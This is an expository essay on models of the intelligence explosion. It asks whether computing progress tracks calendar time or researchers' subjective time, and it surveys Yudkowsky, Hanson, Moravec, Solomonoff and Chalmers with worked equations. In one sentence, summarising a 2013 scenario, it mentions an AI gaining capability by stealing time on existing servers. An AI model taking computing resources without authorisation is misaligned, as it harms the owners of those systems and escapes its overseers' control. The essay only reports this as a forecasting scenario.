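# Calendar time and researcher time in models of the intelligence explosion

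## Moore's law, the intelligence explosion and the origin of the question

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems speed up further improvement. A forecast of how fast this would happen could measure progress against either of two kinds of time. Sidereal time is calendar time, and subjective time is the time researchers experience while they work. The two have matched throughout the history of computing, because computers got faster but the people who designed them did not. They would diverge if machines that think faster than people took over the research, since such machines could do several years of work in one calendar year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in 1996 whether computing would then improve at its old rate per calendar year or at its old rate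 per year of research, and he put the question into equations in 2008.

### Moore's law and exponential growth

The trend behind the question is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, the director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years. Chip makers roughly kept that pace for decades, though progress has slowed since about 2010. The "law" is a pattern in one industry's output, and no physical principle requires it.

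The eighteen-month figure common in this debate refers to computing speed. David House, an executive at Intel, calculated in 1975 that if the number of transistors doubled every two years, chip performance would double in about eighteen months. Writers on AI often call this Moore's law as well. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), for example, states the law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. Yudkowsky used two years in 1996 and eighteen months in 2008, and his reasoning works with either figure. But it requires the quantity that doubles to be speed, because a faster machine finishes a given program sooner, and adding transistors doesn't necessarily have that effect.

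A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in equal periods of time. If it starts at x₀ and has a doubling time T, the time it takes to double, it reaches x₀ · 2^(t/T) after time t. If computing speed doubles every eighteen months, it rises about a thousandfold in fifteen years (ten doublings) and about a millionfold in thirty.

Growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, when the rate of increase is proportional to the amount already there. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, illustrates this with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays him $500 a year. If he spends the $500, his total earnings still climb in a straight line, very slightly steeper than before. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests four fifths of the interest, his holding grows by 4 per cent a year and doubles every seventeen years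 or a little more. The dispute over calendar time and researcher time matters because one side implies that the doubling time of computers would stay constant by the calendar, while the other implies that it would shrink.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion predates the dispute and does not rest on Moore's law. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, proposed it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

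Chalmers (2010) fills in the steps in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than any human will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

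Good's argument implies that machines will keep getting smarter, but not how quickly. Each machine might be much better than the last or only slightly better, and the next step might take a week or a century. In 1996 the economist Robin Hanson argued to Yudkowsky that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings take *longer* over each further step. Good's reasoning does not rule this out.

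Chalmers distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines become faster but not necessarily more intelligent. If processor speed doubles every two years and AI systems of human ability take over processor design, each faster processor speeds up the designers, who then need less calendar time to design the next one. Chalmers says either explosion could happen without the other, though they would work well together. His example is a machine that takes two subjective years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The speed explosion raises the question of whether the doubling time is fixed in calendar time or in researcher time, and the argument for a speed explosion already assumes researcher time.

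### A year of thought in less than a year

A researcher that is a computer program could live through more than a year in one calendar year. A program is a series of steps, and the machine that runs it determines how long they take. If the same program runs with the same inputs on a machine twice as fast, it goes through the same steps and reaches the same result in half the time.

Suppose the program is a working mind, either an AI system designed from scratch or an upload, which is a simulation of a particular person's brain made by scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. On a machine that runs it at the speed of a biological brain, a year's thinking takes a year. On a machine twice as fast, the same train of thought takes six months, so the mind does two years of thinking in each calendar year. At a million times human speed, a year's thinking would take about half a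 minute. Subjective time can be measured from outside, as the time a human of ordinary speed would need for the same thought and work, so none of this requires a view on whether the program is conscious.

The programmer Hal Finney argued in a November 1996 message, *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, that if everyone thought and lived ten times as fast, progress might come ten times faster by the clock but no faster in subjective time. The change would be hard to detect from the inside. People would mainly notice that everything outside had slowed down, so a shipment that used to take a week would seem to take ten. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky describes sped-up citizens who see the planets slow in the sky. He gives them robot hands and sensors that speed up along with their minds, so that they do not spend their extra time waiting for slow equipment.

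### How the question arose

Chalmers credits the argument for a speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the community of computer scientists stays the same size. Once artificial computer scientists had doubled that community, the cost would halve every two years. In his first equation, the community grows at a rate equal to annual spending on AI multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys. In his second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Each quantity therefore speeds up the other, and if spending is ten million dollars a year, the solution becomes infinite after about eleven years. Solomonoff noted that an infinity in science usually means the equations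 have stopped being valid, and he settled on hundredfold growth over the eleven years instead.

In these equations, the size of the research community grows, but the speed at which each member thinks is not a variable. Solomonoff therefore anticipated the question about time but did not quite ask it. Ten thousand extra researchers may contribute a very different amount from one researcher who thinks ten thousand times faster.

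Yudkowsky introduced speed into the argument on 16 November 1996, in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. The message, headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered Hanson's point about increasing difficulty. Yudkowsky wrote that computer power doubles every two years and, on the next line, that it doubles every two *subjective* years. He claimed it followed that computing power would become infinite four years after computers matched human researchers, however hard it was to get smarter. Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need "a bit more detailed argument" to show that the doubling follows subjective years.

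The demand was fair, because the whole argument was the step from the first line to the second, and Yudkowsky had offered no support for it. A day later he announced on the list that he had published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". A version dated May 2001 opens with the question of what happens, if computing speeds double every two years, "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". The lines that follow, which Laurel Papworth (2005) copied into a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, add a step to the argument. It now goes from speed doubling every two years, to every two years *of work*, to every two subjective years of work. The middle line is an improvement because it identifies work as what Yudkowsky supposed was causing the doubling. Later in the essay he predicted a date, 2021.

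Hanson returned to the essay two years later in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), where he called it the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He quoted its explanation that computer speeds double because researchers and technicians find ways to make computers faster, not because of an inexorable physical law. He then looked for a version of the claim that fit the historical record. He objected that if the pace of improvement depended on the amount of thinking devoted to computer hardware, it should have risen as more people joined the field, and he did not believe that it had.

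The exchange resumed in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether AI systems would be able to improve their own capabilities, and how quickly. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of Yudkowsky's contributions, responded to an objection that Finney and others had raised. Finney had pointed out that chip designers already use fast computers to design faster ones, so the feedback loop already exists and may be why progress is exponential. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment. If Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old computers, or were given sealed machines from ten years in the future, he estimated that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen or seventeen. He admitted that he was guessing, and one reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on the hardware of 1998. Yudkowsky then supposed that the engineers were themselves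 programs, running on the chips that their factories produced. A faster chip would then speed up all of their thinking, instead of only giving them a better tool as it does for human engineers.

In the essay he compared two hypotheses, one tying Moore's law to calendar time and the other to researchers' subjective time, and observed that human history fits both. Hanson, commenting under the essay, called the model "extremely stark" and complained that it left out the usual components of even the simplest standard growth models.

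### Yudkowsky's own reservations

Yudkowsky would have largely accepted the word "stark". In 1998, in a reply posted the same day, he had told Hanson that the example illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation. He said that nothing justified assuming that the doubling would continue forever or that AI systems would have exactly human abilities. In 2008 he called the idea of researchers running on their own chips "not the tiniest bit realistic". He also did not find it very interesting, because it dealt with faster minds and left out smarter ones. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but four years of a chimpanzee's thought do not add up to one year of a human's. Anyone who could run minds as software would also soon make more copies of them and try to make them smarter, and his equations include neither.

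Yudkowsky's later work moved further from chips. In 2010 his institute, then called the Singularity Institute, wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it suspected AI to be "primarily a software problem". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated Good's thesis as a question about how much further ability a system gains when it invests its thinking in improving its own ability to think. The system can invest in faster computers, more computers or better algorithms. In the paper's rapid scenario, an AI makes its early gains by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on existing servers, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. Much faster processors, the only thing that improves in the 2008 example, come late in this scenario. Chalmers notes that the 1996 essay is now labelled "obsolete" and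 that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its predicted date or its argument from hardware trends.

The question about time still arises when the research has nothing to do with chips. Suppose AI systems are researching how to train AI systems, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. One can still ask whether the field will advance as far in each calendar year as it used to, or as far in each year of the researchers' own work. The same question applies to drug discovery, mathematics, or any other research whose workers get faster. It remains if the researchers also get smarter, since a smarter researcher still works at some speed.

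In 1998 Yudkowsky defended the example as a "least-case argument", reasoning that if speed alone leads to explosive growth, speed and intelligence together should lead to more. This holds only if the example is conservative in every respect, and it isn't, because although it leaves out smarter minds, it generously assumes that the researchers' hands, instruments and factories keep pace with their thoughts. It also assumes that doubling follows subjective time. Hanson had asked for an argument for this assumption in 1996.

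## The two hypotheses and why the historical record fits both

Anyone who wants to argue for one of the two clocks needs an exact statement of both. Let L be the level of computing technology, measured as the speed of the best chips the industry can build and set to 1 at some starting date. Let t be the number of calendar years since that date, and y the number of subjective years that researchers have worked through since then. The research curve R is the function that gives the level of technology reached after a given amount of research time. The hypotheses are then:

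- Sidereal: L = R(t)
- Subjective: L = R(y), with the same R

The speed factor s is the number of subjective years that pass for a researcher in one calendar year, so dy/dt = s. If s stays constant, y = s · t. For human researchers, s is 1.

The subjective hypothesis needs the words "with the same R" to predict anything. Otherwise, one could draw a new curve for fast researchers to fit whatever they achieved. Since R must stay the same, a forecaster can take it from the human record and has only to decide whether to apply it to calendar time or researcher time.

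In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky uses R(t) = e^t and leaves out the constants. If speed doubles every eighteen months, one unit of t is about 26 months, the time speed takes to grow by a factor of e (roughly 2.7). But neither hypothesis requires exponential growth. Someone who expects chips to stagnate for ten years can make R flat for that period, as Yudkowsky does at one point, but must still say whether those are ten calendar years or ten years of research.

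The sidereal hypothesis has had at least one advocate. Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001 about a chart that extended Moore's law, on its old schedule, past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. He thus treated the calendar trend as basic and expected researchers to become as capable as necessary to sustain it. Yudkowsky cautions that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

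### What counts as subjective time

Yudkowsky's 2008 wording counts as subjective time both the time researchers spend thinking and the time they spend "experimenting and building using a proportional amount of sensorimotor bandwidth". Sensorimotor bandwidth is the rate at which someone can observe and act on the world, whether with eyes and hands or with instruments and machine tools. "Proportional" means that this rate increases with the speed of thought, as it does for his sped-up citizens, who have fast robot hands.

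Research time in this sense excludes the hours a fast thinker spends waiting for slower equipment. For cases where equipment is the bottleneck, *Sustained Strong Recursion* has a separate curve, R_sm, which relates the progress of sensors and manipulators to the time spent using them.

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky explains why elapsed time should matter. He defines time, as an economic resource, as the ability of events to happen one after another, and suggests "serial causal depth" as a more descriptive name. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, and whoever invented the transistor needed someone else to have already discovered electricity and passed the news on. Subjective time therefore applies to a chain of research in which each step uses the result of the one before. It is the time the whole chain would take at ordinary human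 speed.

Subjective time in this definition does not depend on how long the work feels, how many researchers do it, or how intelligent they are. An engineer so absorbed that the week flies past has still worked a week. Ten thousand researchers working for one year and a hundred researchers working for a hundred years both supply ten thousand researcher-years, but the first group has had one year to build on its own results and the second has had a hundred. A brilliant designer who finds in a month what would have taken her colleagues a year has spent one month of subjective time, because she found a shorter chain rather than going faster along theirs.

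The definition sets s to 1 for people as they actually work, including their sleep, meetings and weekends. Counting only the time they spend thinking would give a much smaller number. Yudkowsky guesses in a footnote that the thinking that changed his views over the sixteen years to 2013 would take about twenty days if done without breaks. On that count, a person does about one three-hundredth of a year of thinking per calendar year. Either count works if it is applied to fast and slow researchers alike, because a constant factor only changes the units of y.

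### A night shift, a doubled staff and a doubled speed

Suppose a lab that works an eight-hour day adds a night shift. If the second team picks up each evening exactly where the first left off, the line of research advances two working days per calendar day. For that line, y grows at two years per year, minus the time lost in handovers, even though nobody thinks any faster. If the night team works on a different problem instead, the lab has more people but the original line goes no faster than before.

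Many labs could gain from having researchers work in shifts around the clock. Yudkowsky argues that if a lab closes overnight so that its researchers can sleep, it must be limited more by their brains than by its instruments, since researchers who needed no sleep would speed it up. But round-the-clock shifts could at most triple the working hours of a lab that now runs one eight-hour shift a day.

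If the lab doubles its staff but keeps the same hours, the line of research still gets one subjective year per calendar year, so y does not change. The lab may achieve more, but the new staff add research effort, a third quantity that neither hypothesis treats as a separate variable. As Yudkowsky notes, Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips, so an R based on that history includes the effect of hiring. Using the same R for fast researchers means assuming that their numbers would also grow at the old rate per *subjective* year.

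In the third case, the lab keeps one researcher and runs her at double speed, with equipment to match, so s is 2 and y grows at two years per year. Yudkowsky compares this with computers, where a fast processor can imitate several slow ones by doing their jobs in turn, but several slow processors cannot always imitate a fast one. Similarly, two researchers at normal speed cannot match the faster one if the second has to wait for the first's result before starting.

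| Change to the lab | Subjective years per calendar year | Researcher-years of work per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, ordinary hours | 1 | 1 |
| A second researcher continues the same work at night | up to 2 | 2 |
| A second researcher works alongside the first | 1 | 2 |
| The one researcher runs at double speed | 2 | 2 |

All three changes double the amount of work, but only two can double the subjective time. The double-speed researcher gets her full two years only on work she can do alone. If every other step needs a result from a colleague at ordinary speed, she makes less progress. For L = R(y) to apply to the whole chip industry, everyone involved must speed up, so Yudkowsky's thought experiment has the entire economy running on the chips it makes.

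### Why past data cannot separate them

After fifteen calendar years, human researchers have also lived through fifteen years of research, so both hypotheses give the same level of technology, R(15). The same holds for every other date in the record, since s = 1 makes y equal to t, up to a constant that depends on where one starts counting. It also holds for any shape of R. For example, if the trend slowed after 2010, it slowed equally in calendar time and researcher time.

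Any clock that runs at a steady rate relative to the calendar will fit the historical record. Yudkowsky states the sidereal hypothesis in orbits of Mars. One orbit takes 687 days, so a law that computers become about 2.4 times as fast with each orbit fits the record just as well.

More data of the same kind would not help. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only to the extent that one makes it more probable than the other. Here both hypotheses give each past observation the same probability, so someone who thought the odds were three to one before looking at the history of chips should still think so afterwards. A preference has to come from somewhere else, and Yudkowsky based his on what people know about how engineers improve chips.

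This all depends on s having stayed at 1, and a commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* gave a reason to doubt that it has. He had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, which develops ways to manufacture smaller features. He reported that more computing power made progress there faster, probably almost in direct proportion. He estimated that engineers with computers from ten years in the future would complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. If engineers who wait less for their simulations count as faster researchers, then s has been rising for decades.

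The consequences for R would be large. In the extreme case, the engineers' effective speed has risen exactly in step with their chips, so dy/dt = L. Since L = e^t in calendar time, y = e^t − 1 and therefore L = 1 + y. The exponential curve would become a straight line when plotted against research time. The former engineer's account stops well short of this extreme, because he added that manufacturing research needs a lot of physical experiment, much of which faster computers would not speed up. The exact tie between the hypotheses holds only if, as in Yudkowsky's formulas, a faster simulator counts as technology, whose help is already included in R, and s measures the speed of the researchers themselves. That distinction between tool and researcher is harder to make for someone who spends most of the day waiting for simulations to finish.

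### Goodman's emeralds

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) gives a well-known philosophical example of two generalisations that agree on everything anyone has observed. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some date D, and all of them were green. Goodman calls an object "grue" if someone examines it before D and it is green, or if nobody examines it before D and it is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green. These observations seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as strongly as "all emeralds are green", but the two generalisations predict different colours, blue and green respectively, for an emerald first examined after D.

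"Computing doubles every eighteen calendar months" and "computing doubles every eighteen months of research" fit the historical record equally well, because the designers of every chip so far have worked at human speed (s = 1). The two hypotheses give different predictions only once chip designers work at some other speed.

An obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. Goodman responded by defining a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before D and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before D, and otherwise bleen". To that speaker, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date, so which word looks simple depends on the language one starts from.

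The simplicity of the formula is a poor reason for choosing either law, because it depends on which clock is treated as basic. If calendar time is basic, the sidereal law is L = R(t), which contains no term for how fast anyone thinks. If research time is basic instead, calendar time t is derived by adding up the calendar length of each subjective year, which is 1/s years. The subjective law is then L = R(y), and the sidereal law has to include s.

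Goodman's own solution was to look at past practice. People have used "green" in a great many successful predictions and "grue" in none, so "green" is what he called better entrenched, and where two hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better-entrenched terms wins. Applied to chips, this rule would favour the calendar, because everybody who has ever plotted Moore's law has put calendar years along the bottom. Yudkowsky gives much the same view to one of two speakers in an imaginary dialogue, who insists on projecting transistors per year because that is what people have measured. I find it hard to see much evidence in this habit

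, since the people who drew those graphs had no second clock to choose from.

### Changing the researchers' speed

The emerald case differs from this one in what an experimenter could do. Before D, no examination of an emerald can distinguish green from grue, because any green emerald examined by then is also grue by definition. After D, the test is easy. *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren 2021) describes a version where the date is 2020: a believer in grue deduces that a newly found emerald is blue, looks at it, and sees that it is green. But Goodman's puzzle returns if the definition uses a later date.

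Someone who could change the speed of researchers could test the two hypotheses without waiting for a particular date. Imagine two chip industries with the same knowledge, staff and budgets, one with researchers at s = 1 and the other with researchers at s = 2 and equipment to match. The sidereal hypothesis predicts that after three calendar years, both will have chips four times as fast as at the start. The subjective hypothesis predicts a factor of four for the first industry and sixteen for the second. Nobody can double the speed of human brains, and having researchers work in shifts around the clock would be a weak substitute. With AI systems as researchers, the experiment becomes possible in principle, though the experimenter would have to decide how to measure their research time.

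One such result would not rule out every rival hypothesis. Progress might follow subjective time up to s = 2 but calendar time at s = 10, and a critic could keep moving the threshold, just as the date in Goodman's example can be moved. But the experimenter could keep raising the speed, and the critic would need to explain what changes at the proposed threshold, such as a machine reaching its maximum speed.

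The hypotheses also disagree about what would have happened if the past had been different. If Intel's engineers had lived and worked at double speed throughout the 1990s, one hypothesis implies that their chips would still have doubled in speed every eighteen months, and the other implies every nine. Several philosophers use counterfactuals of this kind against grue. An observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. Warren names Frank Jackson and Peter Godfrey-Smith among those who have built theories on this difference.

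Adina Roskies objected that this begs the question, because a believer in grue could simply assert the opposite about the unobserved emerald. Warren replies that the disagreement would then be about how the world works rather than about words. We know that looking at a stone does not affect its colour from a large body of physics and chemistry that nobody developed to refute grue. Warren says this knowledge rests on abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which he distinguishes from simply extending a pattern.

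For emeralds, this background knowledge is strong enough that nobody seriously defends grue. Nobody has a theory of technological progress as well established as the physics of colour. But people do know some things about chip design, such as which steps are limited by how fast engineers can think and which by how long a furnace takes, and this knowledge bears directly on the question about the 1990s.

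## What each hypothesis predicts when researchers run on their own computers

In Yudkowsky's 2008 thought experiment, researchers run on the chips they design. If they start at human speed on chips of speed 1, their speed factor s always equals the chip speed L. With time measured in months and a doubling time of eighteen months, the research curve is R(x) = 2^(x/18), where x is calendar time t under one hypothesis and research time y under the other. The two hypotheses' predictions for these researchers differ greatly within two years.

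### If progress follows the calendar

Under the sidereal hypothesis, L = 2^(t/18) however much extra time the researchers have. Chips double in speed every eighteen calendar months and are 64 times as fast after nine years, as they would be with human engineers.

Adding up the researchers' speed over the nine years gives about 136 subjective years of work. At the historical rate, that much work should produce 91 doublings, but they produce six.

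Progress per subjective year therefore falls as the researchers speed up. When s is 64, eighteen calendar months contain 96 years of research, so a forty-year career covers less than half of one doubling. At a million times human speed, one doubling would take one and a half million years of work. The exponential curve becomes a straight line when plotted against research time, L = 1 + y/26, and chip speed increases by its starting value every 26 subjective months.

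### If progress follows researcher time

Under the subjective hypothesis, L = R(y). Research time passes at the rate s, and s equals L, so

dy/dt = R(y)

The more research the researchers have done, the faster their chips are, and the faster they do more research. *Sustained Strong Recursion* uses R(y) = e^y, which makes the equation dy/dt = e^y. Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant, and hence

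y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, y grows without limit. By a finite calendar date, the researchers would have lived through an infinite amount of research time and their chips would be infinitely fast.

The speed at time t is s = 1/(C − t). This is hyperbolic growth, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, t = C. If s is 1 when t is 0, C is one unit of time, which for an eighteen-month doubling is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Speed doubles each time the time left until C halves, so the first doubling takes 13 months, the second 6.5 and the third 3.25.

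Yudkowsky also gives a simpler calculation in the 2013 paper that leads to a later date. Speeds double after 18 months, again after 9, again after 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36 months. The two calculations differ in when the researchers receive their faster chips. In the simple version, they work at their original speed for 18 months and then all move to chips twice as fast. In the differential equation, they benefit from every small improvement immediately, so their average speed during the first doubling is about 1.4 times the original, and they do the same 18 months of work in 13 calendar months.

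Intermediate cases fall between the two dates. The total is about 31 months if the researchers upgrade twice per doubling, and about 28 if they upgrade four times. Chips arrive in generations, so 36 months is the more natural figure, even before allowing for the time needed to build a factory.

### A ten-year standstill and a gift of faster chips

Yudkowsky checks the equation against a case where chips made by humans would have stagnated from 2020 until a breakthrough in 2030. R is then flat for ten years of research, and s stays constant during them. If s is 64, those ten subjective years take 57 calendar days, so the date C comes 57 days later and the rest of the forecast stays the same.

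If progress depends on researcher time, the standstill takes less calendar time the faster the researchers are when it begins. Researchers who started at human speed with the technology of 2008 would have reached the technology of 2020 after eight doublings, at s = 256, and the standstill would have lasted two calendar weeks. Under the sidereal hypothesis, it lasts ten calendar years at any speed, so researchers with s = 64 would work for 640 subjective years without getting a faster chip.

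In the 2008 essay's second test, researchers receive chips from six doublings ahead, which they can run on but do not know how to make. Calendar growth becomes 64 times as fast for researchers who run on the chips, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that Intel's human engineers would gain about a month per doubling.

The researchers learn nothing from the gift, so they still have to work out those six doublings themselves. This takes nine years of researcher time, or 51 calendar days at s = 64. Their own chips then match the gift, and they reach C 12 days later. A gift at the start would therefore cut the wait from 26 months to about nine weeks. Under the sidereal hypothesis, the same gift would give the researchers more time to think, but the next doubling would still take eighteen calendar months.

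### Earlier derivations

Together, the two equations that Solomonoff published in 1985 make the research community grow at a rate that rises with the square of its size. He calculated that its size would reach infinity in eleven years on a budget of ten million dollars a year. This time changes relatively little with the budget. It falls to about 4.6 years with ten times the budget and rises to 21.5 years with a tenth of it, so spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long.

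The closest predecessor of Yudkowsky's equation is in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), which assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = e^W. If humans add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V and the solution is V = −1/t, so speed goes to infinity as t approaches 0. This is Yudkowsky's equation with knowledge in place of research time.

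Moravec remarks that the curve might look exponential around t = −1, when V reaches 1. Calculated speeds support this. One year after researchers start to run on their own chips, the chips are 1.9 times as fast as at the start on the subjective hypothesis and 1.6 times as fast on the sidereal hypothesis. After two years, they are 13 and 2.5 times as fast, respectively.

In the version that Moravec considers most realistic, humans continue at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Long before V becomes infinite, it is tiny and chips follow Moore's law almost perfectly. Computers contribute as much as humans when V reaches 1, and V then becomes infinite after exactly one of the old doubling times, or 18 months. Without human help, this would take 26 months. But this version adds human and machine research together, so it is closer to a model of total research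 effort than of elapsed thinking time.

In Chalmers's example, each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. The generations take 2, 1, ½ calendar years and so on, so infinitely many fit within four years, the figure Yudkowsky had given in 1996. Both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level by then, but speed grows much faster. After twenty generations, the machines are a million times as fast and less than seven times as intelligent.

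### Other research curves

Moravec assumed V = e^W because independent innovations multiply each other's benefits. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a better processor design might double the computation from the same number of gates, and a better circuit might double the number of gates in the same space. But he called the assumption "surely too optimistic". New knowledge also makes some old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, so progress might be slower than exponential.

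A slower curve still leads to infinity if the calendar time needed for each subjective year of research falls quickly enough. The next subjective year always takes about 1/R(y) calendar years. If the sum of these times stays finite, an unlimited amount of research fits into a limited calendar time. If R stops rising, each further subjective year takes as long as the last, and the sum grows without limit.

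The table compares four curves, with y in years. The middle column gives the chip speed that human researchers would reach in eight calendar years, and the last column gives the speed for researchers running on their own chips.

| Research curve R(y) | Human researchers | Researchers on their own chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + ln(1 + y) | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| √(1 + y) | 3 | 5 |
| 1 + y | 9 | about 3,000 |
| (1 + y)² | 81 | infinite after one year |

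The third row is the borderline between powers that reach infinity in finite time and those that don't. If human engineers added the same amount of speed every year, their progress would be linear, and researchers running on the chips they designed would make it exponential. Square-root progress under human engineers would become linear. In 1999, Moravec was surprised to find that speed growing with the square of time under human engineers was enough to produce an infinity.

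Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for every power. With any exponent above 1, growth reaches infinity at a finite date, which gets later as the exponent approaches 1. An exponent of 1.1 puts it ten years away. He also tried functions that rise faster than the first power but slower than any higher power. One of these, x(1 + ln x), where x is 1 + y, leads to growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. If the factor in brackets is squared, growth again reaches infinity at a finite date.

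Suppose the curve is bounded, so that chips double in speed every eighteen months of research until they are 64 times as fast, and then can improve no further. Researchers running on their own chips reach that limit after 25.6 calendar months instead of nine years. After that, they live through 64 subjective years per calendar year, but their hardware gets no faster. In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky says that a flat or bounded curve can "bottleneck for a billion years", which he gives as the reason self-optimising compilers do not explode. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, runs faster after optimising itself but then makes no further improvements.

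The limit may already be close for serial speed, the rate at which a processor executes steps one after another. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that serial speed stopped following its exponential trend in 2004. The 2008 thought experiment avoids this problem by assuming that brains do so much in parallel that uploads would run faster on chips with more processors.

In the same comments Yudkowsky told Hanson that with sublinear returns "the recursified version will be slower than the original", where "recursified" means that research feeds back into its own speed. The first two rows of the table contradict this. If the researchers start at human speed and their chips never get worse, s is always at least 1, so y never falls behind t. If R never falls either, R(y) is always at least R(t), so the recursified version is never slower than the original, though weak returns make its advantage small.

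One of his examples, dy/dt = log y, shows how the remark could still be true. The natural logarithm of y is zero at y = 1, so a project that began there would make no progress, and it stays below 1 until y reaches about 2.7. A rate below 1 corresponds to researchers who are slower than people. The first advanced AI might be this slow if, as the 2013 paper allows, it already used a large share of the world's computing power. Even with an exponential R, researchers who started at an eighth of human speed would need about 17 years to reach infinity. Human engineers would complete eleven doublings in that time and would be ahead for most of it.

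Hal Finney made a different objection to Moravec's equations in a 1999 mailing-list exchange. He thought the growth of knowledge could not stay proportional to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more computers and people would cause friction. The equation can include such a loss. If doubling chip speed makes research only 1.4 times as fast, and R is exponential, infinity comes after 52 months instead of 26. A greater loss would postpone it further, but the date remains finite as long as each doubling of chip speed multiplies research speed by the same factor above 1. Finney's objection therefore removes the infinity only if the benefit of faster chips eventually fades.

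### What insiders and outsiders would observe

The infinity appears only in calendar time. At any point in the researchers' own time, y is finite and so is R(y). If the subjective hypothesis is true, the researchers see their computers' performance keep doubling every eighteen months by their own clocks, and they never reach date C.

Hutter (2012) concludes in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, as Finney did in a 1996 message, that people living in a simulated world that speeds up along with them could notice only that everything outside had slowed down. If their speed grows hyperbolically, their endless future fits into a finite stretch of outside time, and the external universe seems to them to slow to a halt. Hutter compares this with an astronaut falling into a black hole, with the roles reversed. The astronaut reaches the centre in finite time by his own clock, but to a distant observer he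 takes forever to disappear.

Outsiders at ordinary speed could at first record events in the simulated world and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Later their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only crude physical properties, such as heat. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they observed with intelligence.

Under the sidereal hypothesis, by contrast, outsiders would see chips improve on the usual schedule, even as the designers became too fast to follow. Only insiders would find the pace of improvement strange, because generations of engineers would work and retire having seen little of it.

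### Whether the infinity refutes the model

Nobody in this debate defends a literal infinity. The 2008 essay rules out infinite computation in finite time unless physical law is different in character from what physicists now describe, and Chalmers says that relativity, quantum mechanics or even a finite supply of energy would stop growth before it became infinite. An equation that predicts an infinity must therefore fail at some point, and forecasters need to estimate how far it could hold before then.

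Yudkowsky estimates that thought could run at least a million times as fast as it does in a human brain without exotic hardware. Neurons fire between about 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation also gives off about a million times more heat than the theoretical minimum at room temperature. If speed cannot rise more than a millionfold, it can double twenty times, which takes thirty years of research. Under the equation, speed reaches this limit about one minute before C. A limit this high therefore keeps the speed finite but barely changes the date.

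The final doublings on this schedule take minutes. No known factory could produce a new generation of chips that fast, so the curve becomes unbelievable before it reaches infinity. Hutter similarly allows that engineering difficulties might stop the process long before computers reach their physical limits. But he argues that today's computers are so far from those limits that reaching them would transform the world almost as much as a true infinity.

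The computer scientist Ed Felten drew a stronger conclusion in a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argued that growth cannot literally become infinite, then treated all growth faster than exponential as ruled out and called exponential growth the obvious hypothesis. Exponential growth can be slow, as in his example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest.

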